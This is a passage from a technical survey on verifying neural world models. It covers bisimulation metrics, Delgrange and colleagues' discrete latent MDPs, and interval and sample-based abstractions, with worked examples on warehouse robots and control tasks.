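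The revision improved learning. Zhang and colleagues added two earlier metric methods, MICo and SimSR, to DrQ-v2, an image-based learning algorithm. Each original method scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven of nine simulated control tasks. One revised version beat plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and the other on all nine, although each average covers only three training runs.

It is less clear that the metric explains the gains in such comparisons. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC did worst overall, while SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric loss, did well. Layer normalisation, which rescales each code to a standard mean and spread, often mattered more than the choice of method. The table gives average rewards out of 1,000, before and after adding layer normalisation.

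| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |
| Hopper, hop | 0 → 12 | 31 → 195 | 0 → 6 | 234 → 207 |

Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders with only the metric loss and measured how close together they put observations that differ only in noise. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next code. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally didn't help. This is fairly good news for extracting a finite model, since next-code prediction is half of what DeepMDP's bound requires. The results also suggest treating the distances these networks learn as rough heuristics for merging states.

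### States that differ only in danger

Even a perfectly computed reward metric can merge states that differ in safety. Suppose a robot in either of two corridors reaches the dock with probability 0.9. Otherwise the run ends with no reward, because the battery runs out in the first corridor or the robot hits a shelf in the second. The rewards and their probabilities match, so the corridors are exactly bisimilar and their distance is 0. Yet the first always satisfies G ¬collision, and the second violates it in one run out of ten. Better training would not help, because 0 is the correct distance under this metric.

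Giving collisions a negative reward separates these two corridors, but the problem can return with an on-policy metric. A policy might always drive slowly through two junctions, with identical results. Driving fast would be harmless at one junction but would hit a forklift at the other. The on-policy distance between them is 0 because the policy never drives fast. The encoder has therefore learned to discard a difference that is needed for model checking that considers every choice of actions, or for a policy that later training has made more likely to drive fast. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

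Comparing labels instead of rewards fixes this. One simple version sets the distance to 1 when two states have different labels and otherwise to the largest value of γW_d over all actions. The dead battery and the collision are then 1 apart, and the two corridors are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 apart. This is closer to the original idea of bisimulation, which came from the theory of concurrent programs and did not involve rewards. Ferns and colleagues adapted their metric from work in formal verification. Delgrange and colleagues similarly require a real state and its abstract state to carry the same labels, but this protects only against dangers that someone has labelled.

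Discounting also hides danger. With γ = 0.9, a collision 100 steps ahead contributes less than 0.00003 to a distance, but a collision at any step violates G ¬collision. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) uses the outcome of a game to define distances that remain meaningful at γ = 1. The first player picks either of the two states and an action there, trying to expose a difference. The second player replies with the best-matching action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. The first player receives the gap between the two rewards, and the game continues from the new pair.

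Such distances can be infinite. If the dock gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, it is infinitely far from the parking bay, and the corridors with dock probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 are infinitely far from each other. If the dock gives the reward only once, the corridors are 0.01 apart, exactly the difference in their chances of reaching it. If the dock is replaced by a collision that gives a reward of 1 once and ends the run, the distance is an upper bound on the difference between two states' highest collision probabilities under any policy. Zurek and colleagues prove their results for finite MDPs, so this distance could be used to compare states in a finite model already extracted from a neural world model, but the theory does not yet cover the network's continuous states.

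## Can a world model be trained so that its latent space is already a finite MDP?

Some world models have discrete latent states. The best known belong to Dreamer, a series of agents that Zidan and colleagues describe as learning their behaviour entirely from a world model's predictions. The second version, DreamerV2, replaced the continuous latent vector with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 classes.

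Discrete codes may improve predictions. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* that such codes may slow the buildup of errors over many steps. A categorical distribution can also represent several distinct outcomes, which DBC's Gaussian could not.

For a model checker, however, DreamerV2's latent space is hardly better than a continuous one. It has 32^32 (about 10^48) possible codes, and even 16 variables with 16 classes would give about 10^19. The codes alone are also not the states of an MDP, because Dreamer predicts the next step from both the code and a continuous recurrent state, so the same code can lead to different next-step predictions.

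Scannell and colleagues' own model comes closer to a finite MDP, because the probabilities of the next code depend only on the current code and the action. For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs two numbers and rounds one to five levels and the other to three, which gives 15 codes. Nearby values get nearby codes, whereas Dreamer's classes have no order. The agent built on this model was competitive with DreamerV3 on simulated control tasks. But even ten such dimensions would give 15^10 codes, about 577 billion, and the codes have no labels for a checker to use.

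### A finite model and its two losses

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use a latent MDP with finitely many states and actions, and they choose the number of states in advance so that the MDP is small enough to check. An encoder φ maps each real state to a latent state, and a second function turns each latent action into a real one, such as a particular motor force. The latent MDP is itself the world model, so there is no need to extract a finite model afterwards.

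Its quality depends on two local losses. One is L_P, the transition loss from the opening section. The other is the reward loss:

L_R = E |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward r̄. Because the latent space is finite, the distance d in L_P can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. L_R and L_P are both averaged over the states that the latent policy visits in the real environment over the long run.

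DeepMDP left open whether such average errors are related to bisimulation. Delgrange and colleagues prove that small losses keep the average bisimulation distance between a state and its latent state small. The guarantee for a particular pair of real states with the same code is weaker, because the bound is multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in each state. If the policy visits each of the two states once in 10,000 steps, this factor is 20,000.

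The true probabilities are unknown, so the method uses samples to bound L_P. It runs the latent policy and records, at each step, the probability the model gave to the latent state that came next. One minus the average of these probabilities estimates an upper bound on L_P. About 33,400 steps are enough for this estimate to be within 0.01 of the bound with 99.5 per cent confidence.

The upper bound can be well above the true loss when the environment is random. In the warehouse from the opening section, driving fast leads to the dock with probability 0.9, to a collision with 0.02 and back to the corridor with 0.08. A perfect model gives the observed outcome an average probability of 0.9² + 0.02² + 0.08² ≈ 0.82, so the bound is about 0.18 even though the true loss is 0. If each action has only one possible result, the bound equals the true loss.

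Merging states itself creates transition loss. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at constant speed, and each latent state covers ten steps. A latent model that matches the real frequencies predicts that the robot stays in the same latent state with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1. The robot actually stays for nine steps and then moves on, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A model that predicts that the robot never moves on has a lower loss, 0.10, even though it never predicts that the robot reaches the end of the corridor. If each latent state covers 100 steps, the loss of the model that matches the frequencies falls to 0.02, and a single latent state for the whole corridor reduces it to 0, so a model can have a low transition loss while distinguishing almost no states.

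### The variational version and its collapse

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez's first method, the VAE-MDP, starts from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. It runs the policy and trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded trajectories. The encoder turns each state into a bit string, a decoder reconstructs the state and action from the bit string, and a transition network predicts the next bit string. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the trajectories. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the distortion (the reconstruction error) and the rate (how far the transition network's predictions are from the encoder's next bit string).

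An encoder can make the rate zero by giving every state the same code, because the next code is then trivial to predict. This is what happened on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, when training used no safeguards. Delgrange and colleagues made three changes to prevent it:

- They gave the rate a weight of 0 at the start and raised it gradually to 1, so that the encoder first learned to reconstruct states.
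- They rewarded the encoder for using many different codes, and slowly withdrew this reward.
- They replayed recordings from rarely used latent states more often. If 10 of 10,000 transitions started in one latent state and 5,000 in another, the first group got a priority of 1,000 and the second a priority of 2.

The last change mattered a great deal. When the method instead sampled the recordings uniformly, the CartPole model collapsed to two latent states.

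With these changes, the latent policies eventually matched the original policies on five standard control tasks, but training was slow. On CartPole, the encoder assigned codes almost at random for about 400,000 steps before it began to learn anything useful. The transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different measure of the gap between two distributions, so progress in training does not by itself guarantee a small L_P.

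### The Wasserstein version

The WAE-MDP, from 2023, puts the local losses directly into the training objective. It minimises

reconstruction error + L_R + β(W + L_P),

where β is a weight, and L_P and W are the transition and steady-state regularisers. During training, L_P measures the latent model's errors on the states that the original policy visits. That is not enough for verification, because the original policy reads the real state and cannot run inside the latent MDP alone. The checker needs a latent policy, and the guarantees depend on the states that this policy visits.

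W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of latent transitions. One comes from running the original policy in the real environment, encoding its states and actions, and using the latent model to predict the next latent state. The other comes from running the latent policy in the latent MDP for a long time. Reducing W distils the original policy into the latent policy, because the latent policy behaves more like the original as W shrinks.

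Two extra networks estimate the Wasserstein distances. Each scores samples from two distributions and is trained to make the average scores as different as possible, under a limit on how quickly the score can change between similar samples. The largest difference it can achieve is its estimate of the distance.

The new objective also avoids collapse without the earlier safeguards. The VAE-MDP compares each state's code separately with a prediction, so an encoder that gives every state the same code can match the prediction perfectly. W instead compares whole distributions. Delgrange and colleagues also make the non-label bits behave like fair coin flips in the latent policy's long-run distribution, so an encoder that used a single code would produce a distribution far from it. Training was up to ten times faster than with the VAE-MDP.

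### Bits for labels and bits that depend on each other

A CartPole code has nine bits. Three are labels that record whether the cart's position is unsafe, whether the pole's angle is unsafe, and whether the episode has ended. The method copies these directly from the real state, so a state and its code always have the same labels. The encoder network produces the other six bits.

For each of the other bits, the network computes a number z and outputs 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent can't train the network through this jump, so training replaces it with a smooth curve, σ(2z/λ), which rises from 0 to 1. A lower temperature λ makes the curve steeper. The finished model uses the sharp threshold.

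The transition network must also predict strings of bits, and the VAE-MDP predicted each bit independently. Delgrange and colleagues use a four-state example to show why this fails. The first bit means "goal" and the second means "unsafe". From the start state, 000, the system moves to the goal half the time and to each of two unsafe states a quarter of the time. The best independent predictions make the three bits 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

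| Next code | Meaning | True probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | start | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100 | goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010 | unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 110 or 111 | goal and unsafe at once | 0 | 4/16 |
| 001 or 101 | no such state | 0 | 2/16 |

The model gets each bit's probability right but not the probabilities of their combinations, so a quarter of the time it predicts a state that is both the goal and unsafe.

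The WAE-MDP uses an autoregressive transition model, which predicts the bits in order, each conditioned on the ones before it. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the other two are certain to be 0. If it is 0, the second is certain to be 1 and the third is 1 with probability 1/2. These rules reproduce the true probabilities exactly.

### What the checker computed

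Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five control tasks. In each, they trained a policy with deep reinforcement learning and then distilled it with the WAE-MDP. In the two tasks with continuous actions, Pendulum and Lunar Lander, the method also reduced the actions to three. The latent policies matched the original scores and sometimes beat them. The improvement may come from treating all states with the same code alike, which can remove erratic reactions to tiny differences. The method had more trouble with policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

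The method adds a labelled "reset" state that the system enters at the end of each episode. The checker then used this state to compute how likely each latent policy was to fail before the episode ended. The table covers the model with the best balance of score and loss for each task.

| Task | Numbers in the real state | Latent states | Upper bound on L_P | What counts as failure | Discounted value |
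|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | reaching an unsafe position or angle | 0.032 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | not reaching the top of the hill | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | not swinging the arm up to its target | 0.002 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | not landing safely | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | ending outside the safe range of angles | 0.035 |

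For Lunar Lander, the table uses the formal definition of failure in the paper's appendix, while the main text describes failure as reaching an unsafe position or angle.

The values in the last column are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so they are not failure probabilities. A failure at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of a failure at the start. The discount matters most for Acrobot, where the agent fails only by running out of time. An episode in the standard task lasts up to 500 steps, so a policy that failed every time would score only about 0.0066 (0.99^500) in the real task. A value of 0.002 therefore does not show that failure is rare.

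The transition losses are also large. At this discount factor, the general bound on the difference between the latent and real values is above 1 for every task, so it doesn't rule out any possible difference. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward computed in the latent MDP with the total the same policy earned in the environment. The two differed by 0.04 for Lunar Lander and by 2.2 to 4.3 for the other tasks. If rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as the theory requires, no total can exceed 50.

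The sizes in the table were chosen to suit what a checker can handle. For Lunar Lander, the 2023 paper used a smaller latent space than the earlier method, with 14 bits and three actions, so that verification would scale better. Even so, a full table of transition probabilities would have 16,384 × 16,384 × 3 entries, or about 800 million.

### Training the latent policy directly and combining rooms

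*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) later makes distillation unnecessary and divides a large task into smaller ones. Its algorithm, WAE-DQN, combines the WAE-MDP with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each action from the latent state alone. As the agent collects experience, the algorithm alternates between improving the latent model and improving the Q-network, and both steps adjust the encoder. The resulting policy runs on the latent MDP from the beginning.

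The method assumes that the environment consists of rooms joined by exits and that someone supplies the map. For each room and exit, WAE-DQN trains a policy to reach that exit without hitting anything dangerous. Standard verification techniques then compute the policy's discounted chance of success in the latent model.

A planner uses these numbers to choose a route through a small MDP, in which each state records the current room and the previous one. The previous room matters because the safest exit may depend on where the agent entered, for instance if a forklift is working between two of the doors. The MDP's actions are the possible exits. Each leads to the next room with the probability that the current room's model gives, and otherwise to a failure state.

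Multiplying these values along a route gives the correct discounted value for the whole route. If the agent takes i steps to cross one room and j steps to cross the next, the discounts multiply to γ^i × γ^j = γ^(i+j), which is the discount for the whole trip. For example, a route through two rooms with values of 0.8 and 0.7 has a value of 0.56. A detour through three rooms with values of 0.9 each has a value of about 0.73, so the planner would take the detour.

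Combining rooms can invalidate the measured losses, because the planner may make the agent enter a room in states that were rarely entry states during training. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a bound still holds if training covers every state in which the agent might enter. The bound multiplies the rooms' average loss by a factor κ, which they give as the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With 10,000 states, a ratio of 1.01 gives a κ of about 10^43, so the bound is of little practical use unless the two distributions are nearly identical.

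They tested the method on grids of 20-by-20-cell rooms in which adversaries patrol, chase the agent and move between rooms. Because the rooms are similar, four policies were enough, one for each direction, instead of 36 for nine separate rooms. An ordinary DQN trained on the whole nine-room grid learned to reduce its contact with adversaries but not to reach the goal, even with extra rewards for getting closer. The bounds on L_P for the four latent policies were between 0.48 and 0.78.

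| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.000006 |

The planner solved grids that the ordinary DQN could not, and it reused the four policies in grids with 25 rooms, but it almost always failed with 49. The predicted value is higher than the measured value in every row, by a factor of about 2 in the first and 760 in the last, although the paper's introduction describes them as close. In the second row, a 70 per cent success rate with a discounted value of 0.010 corresponds to reaching the goal after roughly 420 steps, while the predicted 0.434 corresponds to about 80 steps, even if the agent never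 fails. The combined latent model therefore ranked routes well enough to plan with, but its predicted values were far too optimistic to use as a safety estimate.

The agent in these experiments sees each room as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object. This input is much larger than Lunar Lander's eight numbers, but it still gives the encoder the exact position of every object, which a camera image would not. The training objective also includes the error in reconstructing the input. Delgrange and colleagues warn that for images, this error may need a different distance measure so that it does not outweigh the errors in actions and rewards.

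## How can an abstraction be made to cover everything the network can do?

Delgrange and colleagues average the losses of their latent MDPs, so the losses give little protection against rare dangers. A sound abstraction instead includes every step the network could take from any state, along with some steps it cannot take.

### Cells and arrows

The standard construction has four steps:

1. Choose the region of states to analyse and cut it into cells, usually boxes. Each cell must lie entirely inside or entirely outside every labelled region, so that "collision" is true of all its states or of none. One extra cell, which counts as unsafe, stands for everything outside the region.
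2. For each cell and action, compute a box that contains the network's output for every state in the cell.
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that this box touches.
4. Run a model checker on the resulting graph.

Suppose the network moves from h to h'. Then h' lies in the box computed for h's cell, so the box touches the cell that contains h', and step 3 drew an arrow from h's cell to that one. The same holds at every later step, so each run of the network follows a path of arrows through cells whose labels match those of the states it visits. Computer scientists say that the graph simulates the network. If no path from the starting cell reaches a collision, no run of the network from that cell does either, however long it lasts.

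In the notation of the opening section, the equation φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) becomes φ(F(h, x)) ∈ δ(φ(h), x), where δ now returns a set of cells. This condition is weaker, and the builder can always satisfy it by adding arrows.

But the graph, like the region graphs of Brenner and colleagues' networks, may contain paths that no run follows. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish sound abstractions from complete ones, where a property holds on the abstraction exactly when it holds on the original. If an abstraction is only sound, a property that fails on it may still hold on the original.

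The one-neuron memory h' = tanh(2h + x) shows how this happens. We split its states into two cells, "negative" from −1 to 0 and "positive" from 0 to 1, and assume that the inputs used to hold a memory lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Since tanh is increasing, outputs from the negative cell range from tanh(−2 − 0.3) ≈ −0.98 to tanh(0 + 0.3) ≈ 0.29. This range overlaps both cells, so the negative cell gets an arrow to itself and another to the positive cell. By symmetry, the positive cell also has arrows to both cells.

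A checker would therefore falsely report that a neuron storing "negative" might lose its memory. A neuron that starts at its stored value of −0.958 never rises above about −0.91, even if the input is 0.3 at every step. The arrow is real for some states, since h = −0.1 and x = 0.3 give about 0.10, but a neuron that starts at the stored value never reaches those states. The range from −0.98 to 0.29 is exact, so better bounds on the network would not remove the false alarm. The cell is too wide, and the remedy is to divide it.

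### Bounding a network's output

Checking the extreme inputs is enough to find the exact range of one neuron's outputs over a cell. Finding this range is intractable for a large network, so step 2 uses an approximation that always contains the true range.

The simplest is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Consider a small network that computes

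g(z) = relu(z + 1) − relu(z),

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. For z between −1 and 1, the true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts relu(z + 1) between 0 and 2 and relu(z) between 0 and 1, so it puts their difference between −1 and 2. This range is three times too wide because it combines the smallest value of relu(z + 1), which occurs at z = −1, with the largest value of relu(z), which occurs at z = 1.

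The error grows with depth. Suppose the next layers compute g again on the input 2g(z) − 1, which actually lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives that input a range of −3 to 3 and the new output a range of −3 to 4. For a third copy of g, fed in the same way, it gives an output range of −7 to 8. The computed output widths are 3, 7 and 15, while the true width is always 1.

Linear relaxation, the approach of the CROWN family of algorithms, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of by fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) lies above the line z and below the line (z + 1)/2, and relu(z + 1) is exactly z + 1. Subtracting gives

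(z + 1)/2 ≤ g(z) ≤ 1,

so g(z) lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly right. The shared input z cancels, which interval arithmetic does not allow.

The lines rarely fit so well in a larger network. If a relu's input ranges from l to u and zero lies in between, the upper line is −lu/(u − l) too high at zero. This gap is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1 and 0.05 for a range of −0.1 to 0.1, so smaller cells shrink it by narrowing the range. The gaps add up over units and layers, so linear bounds also loosen with depth, though usually more slowly.

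Overestimates can also grow over repeated steps. Suppose a world model rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees at each step, and a program tracks the possible states with an upright square. Each step tilts the square, and the smallest upright square that contains the tilted one is √2 times as wide. After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the tracked square is 16 times too wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys tools that reduce this growth, including the verifier Verisig, which uses Taylor models (polynomials with an interval for the remaining error) instead of boxes. A cell abstraction avoids unlimited growth because each step starts again from a cell. But it rounds the possible states up to whole cells at every step, and this rounding caused the problem with the one-neuron memory.

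A designer can also make the network easier to bound. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a network that turns a physical state into a camera image, so that a verifier can analyse a controller that acts on images. Apart from one multiplication, the network uses only layers that standard verifiers can bound. It avoids normalisation layers that divide by a standard deviation computed from the input, because verifiers bound that division loosely. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the random latent variable that an earlier type of image generator needed, because a verifier would have to bound the output over the variable's whole range. Both networks generate an image of a given state rather than predicting the next state, but the same design choices would help with a dynamics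 model.

### From arrows to probability intervals

Many world models are random. Suppose the next state is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, which can take any value. Then every cell can reach every other, and a graph of arrows is useless. The abstraction needs probabilities, but these differ between states in the same cell. An interval MDP therefore stores the smallest and largest:

P_low(q, a, q') = min over h in q of P(next state in q' | h, a)

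P_high(q, a, q') = max over h in q of P(next state in q' | h, a)

For example, if we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the one-neuron memory, we must extend the negative cell to all negative numbers, since noise can now push h below −1. If the output before noise is m, the next state is positive with probability Φ(m/0.2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. From the negative cell, m can be anything from −1 to 0.29, so the probability of losing the memory in one step lies between about 0.0000003 and 0.93. This interval is correct but far too wide to be useful. At the stored memory, with an input of 0.3, the probability is about 0.000002.

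To check an interval MDP, robust value iteration assumes that the probabilities always take the worst values that the intervals allow. For the lowest guaranteed collision probability, it repeats

V(s) ← min over a of max over P of Σ P(s') V(s'),

where P ranges over all distributions within the intervals. V is 1 at a collision, 0 at the dock, and initially 0 elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse robot's probabilities are known only within these ranges:

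| Action | Next state | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | collision | 0.01–0.03 | 0.03 |
| fast | corridor | 0.05–0.12 | 0.12 |
| fast | dock | 0.85–0.93 | 0.85 |
| slow | collision | 0–0.004 | 0.004 |
| slow | corridor | 0.44–0.55 | 0.546 |
| slow | dock | 0.45–0.55 | 0.45 |

The worst case can be found without a general optimiser by setting every outcome to its lower bound, then giving the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. For the slow action, the lower bounds add up to 0.89. Of the remaining 0.11, 0.004 goes to a collision and 0.106 to the corridor. With repeated updates, the robot's collision probability from the corridor rises from 0 to 0.004, 0.0062 and 0.0074, and converges to 0.004/0.454, or 0.88 per cent. Driving fast gives 3.4 per cent. Driving slowly therefore meets a limit of 1 per cent for every set of probabilities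 within the intervals.

This bound also holds for the network. At each step, the network's true probabilities lie within the intervals, even if they depend on where in the cell the state is, so the worst case covers them.

Intervals are unnecessary when the randomness has only a few possible outcomes, such as a motor command that sometimes fails. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) handle this case for a neural policy in an environment with known dynamics. They divide each box of states into pieces so that the policy takes a single action throughout each piece, then build an ordinary MDP in which the checker can choose any piece. The highest failure probability over these choices is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. They tested the method on a cart-pole and a pendulum.

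### Interval MDPs from neural dynamics models

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) applies the whole construction to networks that predict the next state. The model has one feed-forward network for each action and adds Gaussian noise to its output. The goal is to find a strategy for choosing actions that maximises the probability of satisfying a property, such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle.

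The method first rotates and rescales the state space so that the noise is independent in each dimension, which makes the probability of landing in a box a product of one-dimensional terms. It then uses linear relaxation to bound the network above and below by linear functions over each cell. Because these bounds are linear, evaluating them at the cell's corners is enough to find a box that contains every possible output. In each dimension, the chance of landing in a target cell is highest when the output is as close as possible to the target's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible. The highest and lowest probabilities therefore come from evaluating a formula at a few points, without a separate optimisation for each pair of cells.

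The interval MDP gives lower and upper bounds that provably contain the network's true probability of satisfying the property under the computed strategy. The program starts with large cells and splits those that contribute most to the uncertainty. The table gives the final sizes and the total times on a laptop.

| System | Actions | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Abstract states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
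| Two-dimensional system | 4 | 3 | 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car (position and direction) | 7 | 4 | 50 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Five-dimensional system | 3 | 5 | 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the car task, a car has to overtake an obstacle and reach a target region. Adams and colleagues sort the starting states into those with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.95, those whose upper bound is below 0.95, and those still undecided. Splitting cells near the corners of the obstacle moved many undecided states into one of the other groups. The final abstraction had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid with the same smallest cells. In the five-dimensional system, the bounds showed that each starting state in a large part of the space succeeds either almost always or almost never. The paper presents these results as maps and doesn't give overall probabilities.

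These neural dynamics models are small, and their states consist of a few physical quantities. Adams and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. For a world model with memory, the cells would also have to divide the hidden state.

These methods check properties of finite runs, which is almost unavoidable with Gaussian noise. At each step there is some chance, however small, that noise carries the state out of the region. Over an unlimited run, the state leaves the region with probability 1, so a useful property sets a time limit or ends the run when it reaches a goal.

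### Removing impossible distributions

An interval MDP can permit combinations of probabilities that the system can never produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the noise falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. From the current cell, the first range leads to cell 1 or 2, depending on the exact state, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. The interval MDP limits each cell's probability separately, to at most 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and at most 2/5 for cells 2 to 5. It therefore permits probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for cells 1, 2 and 3, and zero for the rest. The system can't produce this combination, because the fifth range always leads to cell 5 or 6.

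Suppose that cells 1 to 3 are unsafe and the others are safe. The interval MDP guarantees a safe next step with probability 0. The alternative is a set-valued MDP, which gives each noise range its known probability and lets the worst case choose only among the cells which that range can reach. The worst-case calculation becomes

V(s) = max over a of Σ over c of P(c) · min over s' in q(s, a, c) of V(s'),

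where c is a noise range and q(s, a, c) is the set of cells it can reach. In the example, the fourth and fifth ranges always lead to safe cells, so the guarantee rises from 0 to 2/5.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise ranges, this model's bounds are at least as tight as those of an interval MDP. The table compares the models on a simulated vehicle whose three-dimensional state space is abstracted into 27,001 states. The probabilities are averages over 100 randomly chosen starting cells, and a separate controller is computed from each model.

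| Noise ranges | Model | Guaranteed success | Simulated success | Upper bound | Time to compute controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | interval | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 5 minutes |
| 37 | set-valued | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 11 minutes |
| 101 | interval | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 7 minutes |
| 101 | set-valued | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 24 minutes |

The guarantees are still well below the simulated success rates, so much of the gap comes from the cells. Gracia and Lahijanian did not test neural networks, but their method needs only a box that contains every next state for a given cell, action and noise range, and bound propagation could supply that box.

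### Abstractions built from samples

All these methods need a formula for the dynamics, such as a network's weights. The method in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) needs only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. For the one-neuron memory this constant is 2. Suppose a recorded transition starts at −0.9, in a cell from −1 to −0.8, and ends at −0.85. Every other state in the cell is within 0.1 of −0.9, so with the same input and noise it would have ended within 0.2 of −0.85, between −1.05 and −0.65.

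Each sample therefore gives a box that contains the next states of the whole cell for one unknown draw of the noise. The share of boxes entirely inside a target cell estimates the lower bound on the transition probability, and the share that touch the cell estimates the upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula, then widens the range between these bounds to allow for the limited number of samples.

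The resulting guarantee might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.87. The 95 per cent refers to the data. Up to one dataset in twenty could be so unrepresentative that the abstraction misses some of the system's behaviour, and the guarantee could then be false. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) instead proves that, with high probability, the computed probabilities approach the true ones up to an adjustable error as the number of samples increases.

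*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data needed when the noise in each dimension is independent. The method estimates the probability of reaching each interval along each axis, then multiplies these to get the probability of reaching each cell. This requires far fewer estimates than estimating every cell directly, so each one can use a larger share of the allowed 5 per cent error.

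On a simulated vehicle with a three-dimensional state and 5,000 samples per cell and action, the guaranteed success probability rose from 56 to 76 per cent. On a four-dimensional robot with 810,000 cells, the earlier method ran out of memory, while the factored method guaranteed a success probability of 50 per cent with 1,000 samples per cell and action and 87 per cent with 25,000.

With nine actions, taking 1,000 samples per cell and action requires about 7 billion transitions, and taking 25,000 requires about 180 billion. No one could record that many on a real robot, but a program can sample them from a neural world model. One can also compute a valid Lipschitz constant from the network's weights, whereas for a physical system one has to assume it.

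Samples can never prove that a transition is impossible. In the robot example, the allowed error is split among about 2 billion bounds. If none of 1,000 boxes touches a particular interval of positions, the formula still puts the upper bound on that interval's probability at about 2.4 per cent. With 25,000 samples, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. Nazeri and colleagues point out that every upper bound is therefore positive, which makes the answers to some long-run questions trivial. For instance, if a collision could have a positive probability at every step, the guaranteed probability of never colliding in an endless run is 0, however safe the real system is.

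### Intervals that include zero

If an interval's lower end is 0, as in the slow action's 0 to 0.004 for a collision, the transition may not exist at all. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a positive lower bound. Gaussian noise gives every transition a positive probability, so models like those of Adams and colleagues are stable in principle, but models built from samples often are not.

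The difference matters for properties such as "return to the dock again and again without ever colliding". To check such a property, a program translates it into an automaton that reads the labels of each state, then combines the automaton with the interval MDP. The smallest such automata often have to guess what will happen later. For ordinary MDPs, checkers can use a class of guessing automata called good-for-MDPs automata, and Bahmani and colleagues prove that these also give correct answers for stable interval MDPs. In unstable ones, the worst-case probability of a transition can be zero on one visit and positive on the next, so a guess that looked right may turn out wrong. Unstable interval MDPs therefore need automata that can always guess correctly from what has happened so far.

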